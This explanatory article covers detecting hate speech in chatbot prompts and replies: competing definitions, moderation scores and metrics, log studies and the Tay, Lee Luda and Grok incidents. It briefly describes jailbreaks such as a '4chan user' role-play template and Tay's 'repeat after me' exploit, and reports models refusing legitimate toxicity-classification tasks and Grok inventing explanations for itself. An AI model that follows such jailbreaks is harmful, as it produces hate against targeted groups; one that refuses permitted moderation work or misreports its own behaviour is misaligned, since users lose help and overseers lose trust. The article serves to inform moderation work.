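# Detecting hate speech in what users send to chatbots and what the models produce

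## What counts as hate speech, and where can it appear in a chatbot exchange?

Hate speech detection is the automatic labeling of text, images and other material that attacks or demeans people because of an identity such as religion, ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation or disability. Web platforms built the early detectors to police what their users posted. Detection is more complicated for chatbots, which use a large language model to answer users, because people type in hateful material and the model sometimes writes it too, with or without a request. Providers therefore run detectors on the user's message (the prompt), the model's answer (the response) and, in some products, whatever the model reads in between.

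Every detector needs a definition to apply, and the organizations that write the definitions do not agree.

### Competing definitions

The United Nations, in *Understanding hate speech*, defines hate speech as any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group because of who they are. It can take any form, including cartoons, memes and gestures. The identity attacked can be real or perceived, and the open list of identities includes religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, color, descent, gender, language, economic or social origin, disability, health status and sexual orientation. The target must be people, and the definition excludes attacks on states, their symbols and officials, religious leaders and tenets of faith.

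Trained readers can apply this wording fairly consistently. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) used it in *HATEBENCH* to label 11,016 texts that six language models had produced about 34 identity groups. Two of the researchers labeled each text and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement was 0.846 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Easy cases probably raised this figure, since 3,178 of the texts were refusals or similar non-answers. Agreement was lower, at 0.610, on the output of OPT, an older model from Meta.

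Commercial definitions are narrower in some respects and wider in others. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, runs a moderation endpoint, an online service that scores the text or images developers send it for each category of harm. Its "hate" category covers content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" on eight grounds: race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status and caste. Hateful content about anyone else, such as chess players in OpenAI's example, counts as harassment. The hate category also works only on text, so an image sent without text gets a hate score of zero whatever it depicts, although the United Nations definition expressly includes images.

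A usage policy, by contrast, sets out what customers may do with a product. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using its Claude models to incite, facilitate or promote "hateful behavior", but does not define the term. Separate clauses forbid both discriminatory practices based on protected attributes and conspiracy stories meant to target a group.

The United Nations definition, OpenAI's list and Anthropic's policy treat some mild examples differently. "People from that country are lazy" is hate speech under the United Nations definition, and OpenAI's list includes nationality. Under Anthropic's policy, the answer depends on what the user is doing. Somebody who wants a hundred variations to post online is plausibly promoting hateful behavior, while a novelist who wants the line for an unpleasant character is not. An endpoint that receives only the sentence cannot tell these two people apart.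 "People from poor families are lazy" is also hate speech under the United Nations definition, which includes economic origin, but OpenAI's eight grounds do not, so it counts as harassment there instead. The United Nations excludes attacks on tenets of faith, such as "That religion's creation story is silly," but OpenAI's description has no matching exemption.

Even one company's documents can differ. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, contain no clause on hate speech as such. They prohibit harassment, intimidation, and violence, "including hate-based violence". OpenAI's detector can therefore flag the sentence about lazy foreigners even though the sentence doesn't clearly break OpenAI's rules. This is consistent with OpenAI's advice to developers, which is to treat the scores as signals for their own policies and not as automatic decisions to block.

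Microsoft defines hate much more broadly. The "Hate and Fairness" category in its Foundry platform, where businesses build on AI models, includes personal appearance, body size, harassment and bullying. Its example of low-severity hate is "I hate you! You are so stupid", which doesn't target any identity. Its medium-severity example is a claim that old people should not be hired, although age is not one of OpenAI's eight grounds. The "hate" rates from Microsoft's filter and OpenAI's endpoint therefore measure different things, even on identical text.

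### Toxicity, plain insults and illegal speech

Toxicity is a broader label for rude, insulting or abusive language, whether or not it concerns anyone's identity. Perspective, Google's comment-scoring service, popularized the term. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's moderation endpoint, quotes Perspective's definition of toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment "likely to make people leave a discussion". The paper adds that some researchers use "toxicity" for everything offensive, abusive or hateful, which makes it hard to pool data from different projects.

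Text can be toxic without being hateful. Shen and colleagues generated texts with GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, partly using jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training). They found profanity in 53% of the GPT-4 texts that human readers had labeled as not hateful. Some of these texts were praise with a swear word for emphasis.

Polite hate speech is harder to catch, and a detector that has learned to look for rudeness will tend to miss it. A courteous paragraph arguing that members of some minority should not hold public office is hate speech even though it contains no rude words. Researchers call this implicit hate. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2025), a survey of 372 studies, describes how implicit abuse works through euphemism, sarcasm, metaphor and knowledge that the writer expects the reader to share.

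Under the United Nations definition, an insult is hate speech if it attacks someone for who they are, however harsh or mild it is. "You are a terrible driver" is just an insult, while "You drive like that because you're a woman" is hate speech, even though it is hardly harsher. A crude insult aimed at a member of a minority is therefore not automatically hate speech, and a detector that reacts to any mention of a group's name will make mistakes.

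Illegal speech is a separate category, and what it covers varies by country. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, for example, and the United States does not. The United Nations notes that international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech. That law does prohibit incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence, which is a narrower category. A provider can forbid speech that is lawful where the user lives, and most chatbot rules on hate do so. Providers' own legal duties depend on the jurisdiction and the type of service.

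### Using a slur and mentioning one

The same word can be used to attack someone in one sentence and be quoted or discussed in another. Philosophers of language call this the difference between *using* a word and *mentioning* it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. A person who calls someone a slur is using the word. A journalist who reports what a politician shouted, a witness who repeats a threat in court and a teacher who explains where a slur came from are mentioning the words.

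Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether detectors can distinguish using hateful language from mentioning it. They paired each hateful statement with counter-speech, a reply that disputes it. One statement calls feminism "a divisive force in society", and the reply repeats that phrase to say that people who have read only feminism's detractors come to believe it. On average, the reply shared a run of more than three words with the statement. People writing informally often leave out the quotation marks that would signal a mention.

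When researchers asked GPT-4 whether a text used a hateful statement or only mentioned it, the model misclassified 20% of the replies countering such statements as use. When asked whether a text was hate speech, it wrongly flagged about 9% of the counter-speech, while Perspective's toxicity and identity-attack scores each flagged about 20%. These figures are weak evidence of current accuracy because the systems date from 2023 and the margins of error run to several percentage points. The link between the two mistakes is more likely to hold for newer systems. Across hate speech and misinformation together, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the replies it had misclassified as use, against 5% of those it had correctly classified as mention. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors.

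Definitions differ in how they treat text that mentions hate speech without endorsing it. The 2022 rules from Markov and colleagues allow neutral statements about a group and quotations of hateful remarks "in order to provide commentary". The purpose of a quotation matters because people can also quote a slogan to spread it while disowning it. Microsoft rates slurs in research papers, dictionaries and direct media quotes as low-severity hate instead of safe, and gives some text that defends an identity group the same rating. A customer who blocks everything rated low severity or higher may block those texts.

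Reclaimed slurs are even harder to classify. Members of a group sometimes take up a word that others used against them and apply it to themselves with pride or affection. They are using the word rather than quoting it, so the rule about quotation does not help, and whether it is hateful depends largely on who is speaking. A chatbot seldom has reliable information about that. The user may claim to belong to the group, but anyone can make that claim falsely. When the model itself writes the word, group membership cannot justify it because the model belongs to no such group.

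People very commonly quote or discuss hate speech with chatbots without expressing hatred themselves. They ask chatbots to translate abuse they have received, summarize an extremist pamphlet or explain a coded phrase. OpenAI warns that its moderation endpoint may also flag a reply that declines a harmful request, because the reply discusses the harmful content.

### Following one exchange

Suppose a social network has a built-in chatbot, and a user tags it under a post to ask what people are saying about the new mosque in town. The request is harmless, but hate speech can still enter at several points before the answer appears in public, and a check can be placed at each of them.

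The prompt comes first, and an input filter can check it. In a guide for developers, OpenAI describes running the filter before the model starts or, to save time, alongside it. If the filter flags the prompt while the model is running, the application discards the answer and shows a stock message, but still pays for the answer. In the mosque example, the filter finds nothing in the prompt.

Next the application gathers the context, which is everything else the model reads before answering: the operator's instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, search results and other people's posts. Some of the posts about the mosque are hateful. Neither the user nor the model wrote them, and a filter that examines only the user's message misses them. Microsoft offers a check at this point for agents, which are systems that let a model call tools such as a search engine. Its guardrails can scan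 the user's input, the call that the model sends to a tool, the material that the tool returns, and the final output. The two tool checks are still in preview and run only if the developer switches them on. OpenAI's endpoint also covers what tools return when it appears in the conversation, but not the tools' names and descriptions.

No separate filter acts while the model writes its answer, but the provider's training has already shaped its behavior, including what it declines to write. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, call such retraining "passive" moderation and use "active" moderation for an extra layer on top of the model that blocks an answer. The two fail in different ways. A poorly trained model might repeat the claims in the hateful posts as local opinion, where a well-trained one might summarize the posts critically. A filter on top can only pass or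 stop the text it receives.

An output filter can check the response before the user sees it. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark of systems that supervise language models, distinguishes input moderation, which looks for harmful requests, from output moderation, which looks for harmful responses. It uses the same eleven content categories for both, including hate speech. Streaming complicates the output check. Many chatbots show the response piece by piece while the model is still writing, but OpenAI's endpoint returns its scores only once the response is complete.

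Finally, the answer appears under the original post, where strangers can read and share it. At this stage, the social network's moderation can act, and so can the slower checks that chatbot providers run in the background. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists automated classifiers, user reports and human review, with penalties that include warnings, closed accounts and a block on sharing particular content.

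On social media, a person writes a post, the platform publishes it, and a detector or a complaint usually brings it to a moderator afterward. The European Union's Digital Services Act, as Stanusch and colleagues point out, defines content moderation around material that users of a service provide, with remedies such as demotion, removal and account suspension. A chatbot's answer does not fit this definition easily, because the provider's own system produced it. The provider can also stop the text before anybody reads it, which social media platforms mostly cannot do.

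That opportunity makes mistakes harder to see. People whose posts are wrongly removed know what they wrote, but when Microsoft's Copilot answered election questions in July 2024 with the stock line "Looks like I can't respond to this topic", users could not know what it would otherwise have written. To study such blocks, outsiders have to send many prompts and count the refusals, as Stanusch and colleagues did in ten languages, and the same prompt can produce a different answer each time.

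### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most filters give a text a numerical score before deciding whether to flag it. OpenAI's endpoint scores each category from 0 to 1 according to how confident the model is that the text belongs in it. A score of 0.9 for hate therefore means that the text is very probably hateful, not that it is extremely hateful. The system treats a text as hateful if its score is above a threshold. Developers can set their own thresholds, but OpenAI warns that these may need adjusting when it updates the underlying model. Microsoft has customers choose a severity level instead. Its labels are easy to misread, because the "Low" setting flags everything from low severity upward and so blocks the most, yet the documentation describes it as "least restrictive".

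Any threshold produces both false positives, which are acceptable texts that the filter flags, and false negatives, which are hateful texts that it passes. The invented counts below describe a filter that examined 10,000 messages, 100 of them hateful.

| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 40 | 9,860 | 9,900 |
| Total | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 |

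Precision, the share of flagged texts that are hateful, is 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall, the share of hateful texts that the filter flags, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.73 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a filter cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or almost nothing.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more hate speech. If the filter now flags only 60 messages, 55 of them hateful, precision rises to 92%, recall drops to 55%, and F1 drops to 0.69. Whether that is worse depends on the product. OpenAI suggests that a creative writing platform might accept a higher threshold on sensitive topics and let more through. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but few providers care about both equally.

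Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor guide to how well a filter detects hate. The filter in the table is 99.4% accurate, but a filter that never flags anything would score 99%. Hate can be even rarer in real traffic. Markov and colleagues found it in 0.17% of randomly sampled texts from OpenAI's traffic in 2022. The sample seems to have been about 6,000 texts, so the figure rests on roughly ten cases, but hate was clearly rare. At that rate, 10,000 messages contain 17 hateful ones. If the filter in the table kept the same error rates, it would catch about 14 of them and wrongly flag about 40 acceptable messages, and its precision would fall from 67% to about 25%. Precision measured on a test set that is half hateful can therefore be far higher than precision in real use.

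Two variants of these measures are common in research on hate speech. Shen and colleagues report a macro-averaged F1, which is the average of the F1 for hateful texts and the F1 for acceptable ones. For the table above, that gives 0.86 instead of 0.73 for the same filter. The other variant is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall at every possible threshold, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports that the endpoint's model scores 0.790 on this measure for hate and 0.711 for hate that includes threats, in tests on public data from September 2024. A filter that guessed at random would score about the share of hateful texts in the test set, so these scores are comparable only when the test sets are the same.

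## Does the hate come from users or from models, and why check both?

Public logs of chatbot conversations suggest that users start most hateful exchanges, usually by asking for hateful text about someone else. Models differ greatly in how much of this text they write. Some have also produced abuse that nobody requested, so checking only the prompts would miss some abuse.

### What the conversation logs show

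Companies seldom publish what people type into their chatbots, so researchers have collected their own logs by offering free access to models. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered about a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models between April 2023 and May 2024, from people who agreed to publication. They ran both OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Detoxify, an open-source toxicity detector, on the user and model messages. For comparison, they also ran the endpoint on a sample of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar log from 2023.

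| Log | Classifier | User turns flagged | Model turns flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | OpenAI endpoint | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| WildChat | Detoxify | 8.12% | 3.91% |
| WildChat | Either one | 10.46% | 6.58% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (sample) | OpenAI endpoint | 3.08% | 4.12% |

Users produced more of the flagged turns in WildChat, while models produced more of them in the LMSYS-Chat-1M sample. Every prompt in LMSYS-Chat-1M has one reply, so at least a quarter of the flagged replies in the sample must have followed a prompt that the endpoint did not flag. The sample was small, though, and the two sides differed by only about 20 turns. In WildChat, flagged replies were more common than flagged prompts during April and May 2023, and less common after June. Zhao and colleagues attribute the change mainly to OpenAI's June 27 update to its models.

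Very little of this material was hate speech. The endpoint classed 88.5% of the flagged user turns in WildChat as sexual. It found hate in 0.14% of turns and harassment in 0.70%, though the paper does not specify whether these figures cover prompts, replies or both. The hate figure is close to the rate that Markov and colleagues found in OpenAI's traffic. The rate for Detoxify's nearest category, "identity attack", was higher, at 0.38%, but the researchers had set its threshold at only 0.1.

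The full log in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a clearer view of hate in the replies. It contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected between April and August 2023, mostly through Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged at least one message in 54,427 conversations, about 5% of the total. It flagged 3,591 of these for hate, or 0.36% of the total.

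Zheng and colleagues also counted flagged replies for some of the models. Alpaca-13B, an open model without safety training, wrote replies flagged for hate in 266 of its 62,469 conversations. Llama-2-13B-chat, which Meta had trained to decline harmful requests, did so in one of 29,971. Alpaca's rate was about 130 times higher. Its users were somewhat more provocative, since 4.9% of its conversations contained a prompt flagged for any reason, against 2.8% for Llama 2, but that difference is much too small to explain the gap, most of which probably comes from the models' training.

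The third study, *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026), reanalyzed the 777,453 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M to see how often users mistreat chatbots. The endpoint had flagged 3.65% of the 1.5 million user turns for any reason and 1.10% for harassment or hate, which the study combines. The researchers added a word list to find hostility aimed at the chatbot. An AI judge checked 76 of the turns flagged by the list's identity-hate section and found only one real case.

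Most of the flagged text asked the chatbot for toxic content. Of 223 turns that the endpoint had flagged for harassment or hate but the researchers' word list had not, only 18 (8.1%) attacked the assistant, and the rest were requests for toxic content. Most commonly, users followed a template, telling the model to imagine belonging to some group and say something toxic. Others asked for racist stories or jokes. After correcting for false alarms, Zeng and colleagues estimate that users mistreated the assistant in 0.90% of their turns, a figure that includes jailbreaks and sexual pressure as well as insults.

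Users often had this material ready before the conversation began. The endpoint flagged 1.44% of opening messages for harassment or hate, but only 0.50% of second messages. The rate for opening messages varied from 0.20% to 7.03% between models, a much wider range than for later messages. Users write their first message before the model has replied, so much of this variation must reflect who chose which model and what they wanted to try. Copied messages exaggerated the variation. The ratio between the highest and lowest rates fell from 36 to 15 once the researchers removed repeated openings.

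Models may still make some users angrier. After a reply containing an apology or a refusal, the odds that the endpoint would flag the user's next message for harassment or hate were about 1.6 times higher, even allowing for whether it had flagged the previous one. This is only a correlation, and apologies and refusals are common in conversations that are already going badly.

All these conversations took place in 2023 and 2024, with models that companies have since replaced. Classifiers labeled the messages, and they miss many toxic ones. At least one of the two classifiers used on WildChat flagged 10.46% of user turns, but both flagged only 3.73%, and manual checks showed that most of the turns flagged by just one were toxic. The endpoint also judged each message without the rest of the conversation.

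The users were also unusual. WildChat and Chatbot Arena required no account, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity drew people who wanted to write things they would avoid elsewhere. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of story writing in WildChat, notes that heavy users dominate the log compared with a random sample from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Only 211 WildChat users sent one jailbreak prompt for erotic stories a total of 3,903 times. Visitors to Chatbot Arena often came to test a model's limits. The logs therefore probably overstate how often ordinary users send openly hateful prompts, although the classifiers also miss implicit hate, which lowers the measured rate.

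### Figures from providers

More recent figures from the companies are less detailed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with its GPT-5.6 Sol model would break the company's harassment policy. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each and labeled the results automatically. At that rate, a service handling 100 million turns a day would produce about 8,600 such replies daily, before any separate filter acted. The forecast covers harassment, not hate speech specifically, and it excludes conversations with images and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. OpenAI warns that the labels may be imprecise for rare behavior.

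OpenAI also publishes scores for hate on prompts that it chose because earlier models handled them badly. In October 2025, it reported that an updated GPT-5 avoided unsafe output on 85.3% of the prompts about non-violent hate, up from 80.0% for the August version. These scores help compare models on difficult requests but cannot show how common those requests are.

Account bans give even less information about hate. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. The total covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, and Anthropic gives no separate number for hate.

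European law requires some reporting by category, and OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how the company counts its moderation decisions for this purpose. If OpenAI removes an item and closes the account behind it, the report records two actions. It lists warnings as suspensions, and it sorts complaints by what the complainant alleged, even when reviewers found a different violation or none. Because these totals describe OpenAI's enforcement work and nobody can convert them into the share of prompts or replies that were hateful, the older logs remain the better evidence for comparing users with models.

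### The four combinations of prompt and reply

A user's message and a chatbot's reply can each be hateful or harmless, which gives four combinations. Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022), in *Why So Toxic?*, measured all four before ChatGPT existed. They sent two small chatbots comments from Reddit and from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They scored each comment and reply for toxicity with Google's Perspective and counted scores of 0.5 or more as toxic. The table gives their results for one of the chatbots, BlenderBot-small.

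| Prompt | Reply | 4chan comments | Reddit politics comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Toxic | 3.17% | 1.04% |
| Toxic | Not toxic | 24.98% | 14.91% |
| Not toxic | Toxic | 5.21% | 0.97% |
| Not toxic | Not toxic | 66.64% | 83.08% |

Sometimes both the prompt and the reply are hateful, as when a user asks for ten jokes about a minority and the model writes them. A filter on either the prompt or the reply can catch this exchange if the user asks openly. Jailbreak prompts are harder to judge because they often tell the model to play a character, and the hateful words appear only in the reply. One such prompt, which Zhao and colleagues label "4chan user", appears 408 times in WildChat, and at least one classifier flagged the reply as toxic in 61% of those cases.

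A prompt can contain hate speech even when the request is legitimate and the reply is harmless. For example, a user might paste in a post claiming that immigrants are a disease and ask for help answering it, and the model writes a rebuttal. A forum volunteer might paste in a hateful comment to ask whether it breaks the rules. Some models have failed at these tasks because they reacted to the quoted material. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-chat to classify toxic messages in 2023, it refused nearly every time, and Anthropic's Claude 2 also declined some of the tasks.

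Sometimes the user endorses the hateful text and the reply is still harmless. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes 553 conversations in which chatbots talked to people who had posted toxic comments online. One user defended a comment by insulting the other person's nationality. The researchers found the bots "unflappable", and some users seemed to welcome their suggestions for arguing more constructively, such as giving evidence and asking questions. A filter that blocked hateful prompts would have ended some of these conversations early.

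Translation doesn't fit the scheme well. If a woman receives a threatening note in a language she can't read and asks what it means, an accurate translation is itself hateful text. Both filters may flag the exchange, but blocking it would be a mistake.

A model can give a hateful reply to a harmless prompt. For example, a user might ask why rents have risen in a town, and the model might blame an ethnic group. In the 4chan test, 62% of BlenderBot-small's toxic replies followed comments that Perspective had scored as non-toxic. Toxic comments led to toxic replies more often than non-toxic comments did (11% against 7%), but there were far fewer toxic comments.

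Si and colleagues then tried to trigger such replies. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on non-toxic comments that had drawn toxic replies, and used it to write similar ones. The selected prompts drew toxic replies 3.27% of the time from a medium-sized BlenderBot, 6.67% from a large one and 8.27% from another chatbot, DialoGPT. Many of the original comments mentioned race, gender or politics, and questions seemed more likely than statements to draw toxic replies. A low Perspective score does not prove that a comment was harmless, particularly on 4chan, where plenty of hate is polite or coded. Some of the "non-toxic" prompts may therefore have contained hate that provoked the toxic replies.

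Training has since reduced the problem. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) gave seven open models sentence openings to continue. On non-toxic openings, the toxicity rate was 20.3% for the original Llama 3.1 8B and 2.6% for the version trained to follow instructions. For Mistral 7B, the rates were 21.7% and 4.7%. On toxic openings, even the trained versions of Llama and Mistral scored 63% and 79%. The paper describes these percentages partly as average scores, so they are more useful for comparing models than as exact rates. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and their output contained fewer attacks on identity than profanity and insults.

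*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) found a lower rate with OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Only 0.6% of its replies were toxic, on a mix of neutral prompts and prompts that had drawn toxic replies from older models. Most prompts never produced a toxic reply from any model in the study, even after many attempts. None of these experiments measures hate speech separately, but they all indicate that unprovoked toxicity has become uncommon in models trained for chat. Toxicity still occurs, and an operator's instructions or other people's posts can trigger it. Grok's antisemitic replies on X in July 2025 are the best-known recent example of a public chatbot producing hate.

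**A harmless prompt and a harmless reply.** A user asks for recipes for Ramadan and gets them. Nearly all real exchanges are like this, so they give filters the most chances to raise false alarms. If a provider ran the invented filter from the previous section on both prompts and replies, it could wrongly flag up to 80 of 9,900 acceptable exchanges, twice as many as with one check. The total would be lower if both checks wrongly flagged some of the same exchanges, for instance because each reacted to the word "Muslim".

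### What a single filter misses

An input filter on its own lets through every hateful reply to a prompt that looks harmless, and it blocks many exchanges that would have turned out fine. If Perspective had screened the comments sent to BlenderBot-small in the 4chan test, with no other safeguard, it would have blocked 28% of them, although the chatbot's replies to almost nine in ten of those were not toxic. It would also have missed most of the toxic replies. A modern guard model, which is a language model trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe, should classify individual messages more accurately than Perspective, but as an input filter it would still run before the chatbot had written its reply.

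Users can also spread a request for hate speech over several messages. Someone might ask for a fictional village, then for a quarrel between two families, then for a speech by one of the fathers about the other family's religion. Each message is acceptable alone, so a filter that reads only the latest one has little evidence of the user's aim. An output filter can catch the speech when the model produces it.

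An output filter that reads only the reply can miss hate, because some replies are hateful only in combination with the prompt. If a user asks whether a certain ethnic group is less intelligent than others and the model replies "Yes, that's right", the reply contains nothing hateful when read alone. The filter therefore needs the prompt as well, but some guard models then classify the prompt instead of the reply.

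Other replies are harmless as text but useful to someone with a hateful purpose. A user who says they want to frighten Jewish families out of a neighborhood might ask the model to sort a list of residents by the likely origin of their surnames. The reply would be a plain list of names, and the reason the model should not produce it would appear only in the prompt.

The prompt may also contain warning signs about the user. If someone describes a plan to attack a synagogue and the chatbot urges them to talk to somebody and stay away from the building, an output filter would rightly pass the reply, and a provider that checked only outputs would never learn of the plan. The signs can also be spread over a long period. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which typically no single message reveals a harmful intention, although the whole conversation can make it clear. OpenAI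 also tested the model with a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations, and reports that Astra improved on earlier models in all of these tests. However, the tests covered self-harm and violence, and people who express hatred without planning violence are far more numerous, so a system tuned to notice dangerous users could easily flag many who are only offensive.

An output filter also cannot detect repeated abuse of the service. A user might send 200 requests for racist slogans and receive 200 harmless refusals. OpenAI considers past and repeat violations when it decides on a penalty, which requires some record of what users asked for. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes several classifiers, themselves versions of Claude, that can monitor the same conversation at once for different kinds of violation, and says that the company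 also acts against accounts.

Insults aimed at the chatbot are a weaker reason to check prompts, because they have no human target and, by Zeng and colleagues' estimate, are rare. They can matter later if a company trains new models on its users' conversations, but the company can remove them when it prepares the data, without checking anything during the chat.

### The case against scanning prompts

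The simplest objection to checking both is that every additional check takes computing power and may delay the answer. But prompts are usually shorter than replies. They averaged about 70 tokens (the word fragments that models process) in LMSYS-Chat-1M, against 215 for replies, and 296 against 441 in WildChat. At those lengths, a provider that already checked replies would have had to check between a third and two-thirds more text to cover prompts too. Long documents and search results included in prompts would raise that figure today. But a filter that stops a prompt before the model starts saves the computing power needed to generate a reply.

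Privacy is a more serious concern. People confide in chatbots and may have to quote abuse to describe what happened to them. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), another study of stories in WildChat, warns that the conversations often contain private or identifying information, even though Zhao and colleagues had removed the names, phone numbers and similar details that their software found. Its researchers could also link conversations that seemed to come from one person using several internet addresses. A filter that sends prompts to an outside company exposes this material to another organization, and an employee may read flagged conversations.

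Defenders of scanning can answer that the chatbot has to process the prompt anyway, so an automatic check that produces a score and then deletes it reveals little more. Most of the privacy risk comes from storing conversations, having people review them and passing them on. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data between January and June 2026. Such requests can cover any stored conversation, whether or not a filter has flagged it, so storing conversations for less time would protect users more than ending scanning would.

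Providers can also moderate messages without an outside company. Zheng and colleagues trained a small open model, Vicuna-7B, to do this, using about 1,000 flagged examples from each of five categories. On a hard test of about 110 messages, it got an F1 of 0.65, not far behind GPT-4's 0.71. The test was too small to show which was better, but it showed in 2023 that a provider could run a usable filter on its own machines.

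The third objection is that scanning discourages legitimate questions. A historian of Nazi propaganda, a teenager who has started to doubt what he read on an extremist forum, and a woman who wants to understand the slur shouted at her all have reason to type hateful words. If they expect a warning or a ban, they may not ask. Researchers cannot measure this effect from conversation logs, because people who stay away do not appear in them.

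Providers sometimes ban users by mistake. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans and reversed 42,000 of them, or about one in nine. The appeals covered all kinds of bans, and many banned users never appeal, so these figures do not give an error rate for hate speech. The reversals still show that users need a way to challenge a decision. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 system card that its stricter cybersecurity safeguards can hinder harmless users, and it lets them retry a prompt on a less capable model.

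A provider can reduce the discouragement by treating a flag on the prompt as information instead of a reason to block it. OpenAI took a related approach in training GPT-5. Earlier training taught models to either answer a request or refuse it. The new method, "safe-completions", rewards the model for being as helpful as it can while keeping its own output safe. OpenAI developed it mainly for biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be safe and a detailed one dangerous. It suits hate speech at least as well, since the same hateful paragraph can be sent by its author, its target or a moderator.

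Under this arrangement, the historian's prompt would score high for hate but still reach the model, and the output filter would use the prompt to interpret the reply. The provider would block a prompt outright only when no acceptable answer was likely, and involve a human reviewer only for threats or persistent abuse. This would remove most of the practical reason for a historian or a target of abuse to avoid asking, provided the company explained the rules and kept to them, but it would not satisfy people who object to any record of what they type.

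## What went wrong when public chatbots posted hate speech?

Three chatbots became notorious for hate speech, which came from a different source each time. Users typed much of it into Microsoft's Tay in 2016. South Korea's Lee Luda, which its developer suspended in 2021, had learned it from people's private messages. Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, seems to have picked it up from other people's posts in July 2025, while following instructions to match their tone.

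### Tay and Lee Luda

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, with the persona of a 19-year-old American woman. Users soon baited it into racist and antisemitic posts, including praise of Hitler, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The simplest method was to write "repeat after me" followed by a message, which Tay then posted under its own name. A filter on either the prompt or the reply could have caught the crudest of these posts. Tay also wrote offensive replies that were not repetitions, such as "It was made up" when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened.

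Microsoft had prepared stock answers for its chatbot Tay on some sensitive topics, such as the death of Eric Garner at the hands of New York police, but no such list can cover everything users might ask. Before Microsoft withdrew it and apologized, Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, about 100 a minute, which was too many for any team of moderators to read before they were posted.

Lee Luda had a similar persona, a 20-year-old female student, but talked to people one at a time on Facebook Messenger. Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, launched it in December 2020. It attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, over 80% of them teenagers, according to The Korea Times (2021). To make it sound natural, the company had trained it on a huge collection of messages between couples on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app. The model reproduced the prejudice in these messages.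 In screenshots described in PinkNews' *AI chatbot Lee Luda pulled after it started ‘really hating’ lesbians* (2021), it claimed to "hate" Black people and to find lesbians "creepy".

At least one of the hateful remarks by Scatter Lab's chatbot Luda answered a plain question about what it thought of lesbians, so a check on the prompt would have found nothing. A filter on the chatbot's output had a better chance of catching the remarks because they were blunt. Scatter Lab apologized and took Luda offline in January 2021. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes the debate that followed over whether the company was to blame for not filtering such remarks in advance.

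### Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025

X users call on Grok by mentioning it in a post, often to settle an argument, and its answer appears publicly in the thread. For several hours on May 14, 2025, many of these answers brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that a South African court and experts have rejected, even when users had asked about something unrelated. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about a baseball player's salary and got a discussion of attacks on white farmers. Users who asked about Medicaid cuts or a streaming service's new name got similar replies. Many of the replies were later deleted.

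xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation. Somebody had changed it at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to direct Grok toward "a specific response on a political topic". The company has a review process for such changes, but it "was circumvented in this incident", according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

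xAI's statement did not identify who made the change. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* suspected Musk, who has often promoted the theory, but conceded that there was no proof. Grok told one user that its "creators at xAI" had instructed it to raise the subject. That is poor evidence, because chatbots often invent explanations for their own behavior.

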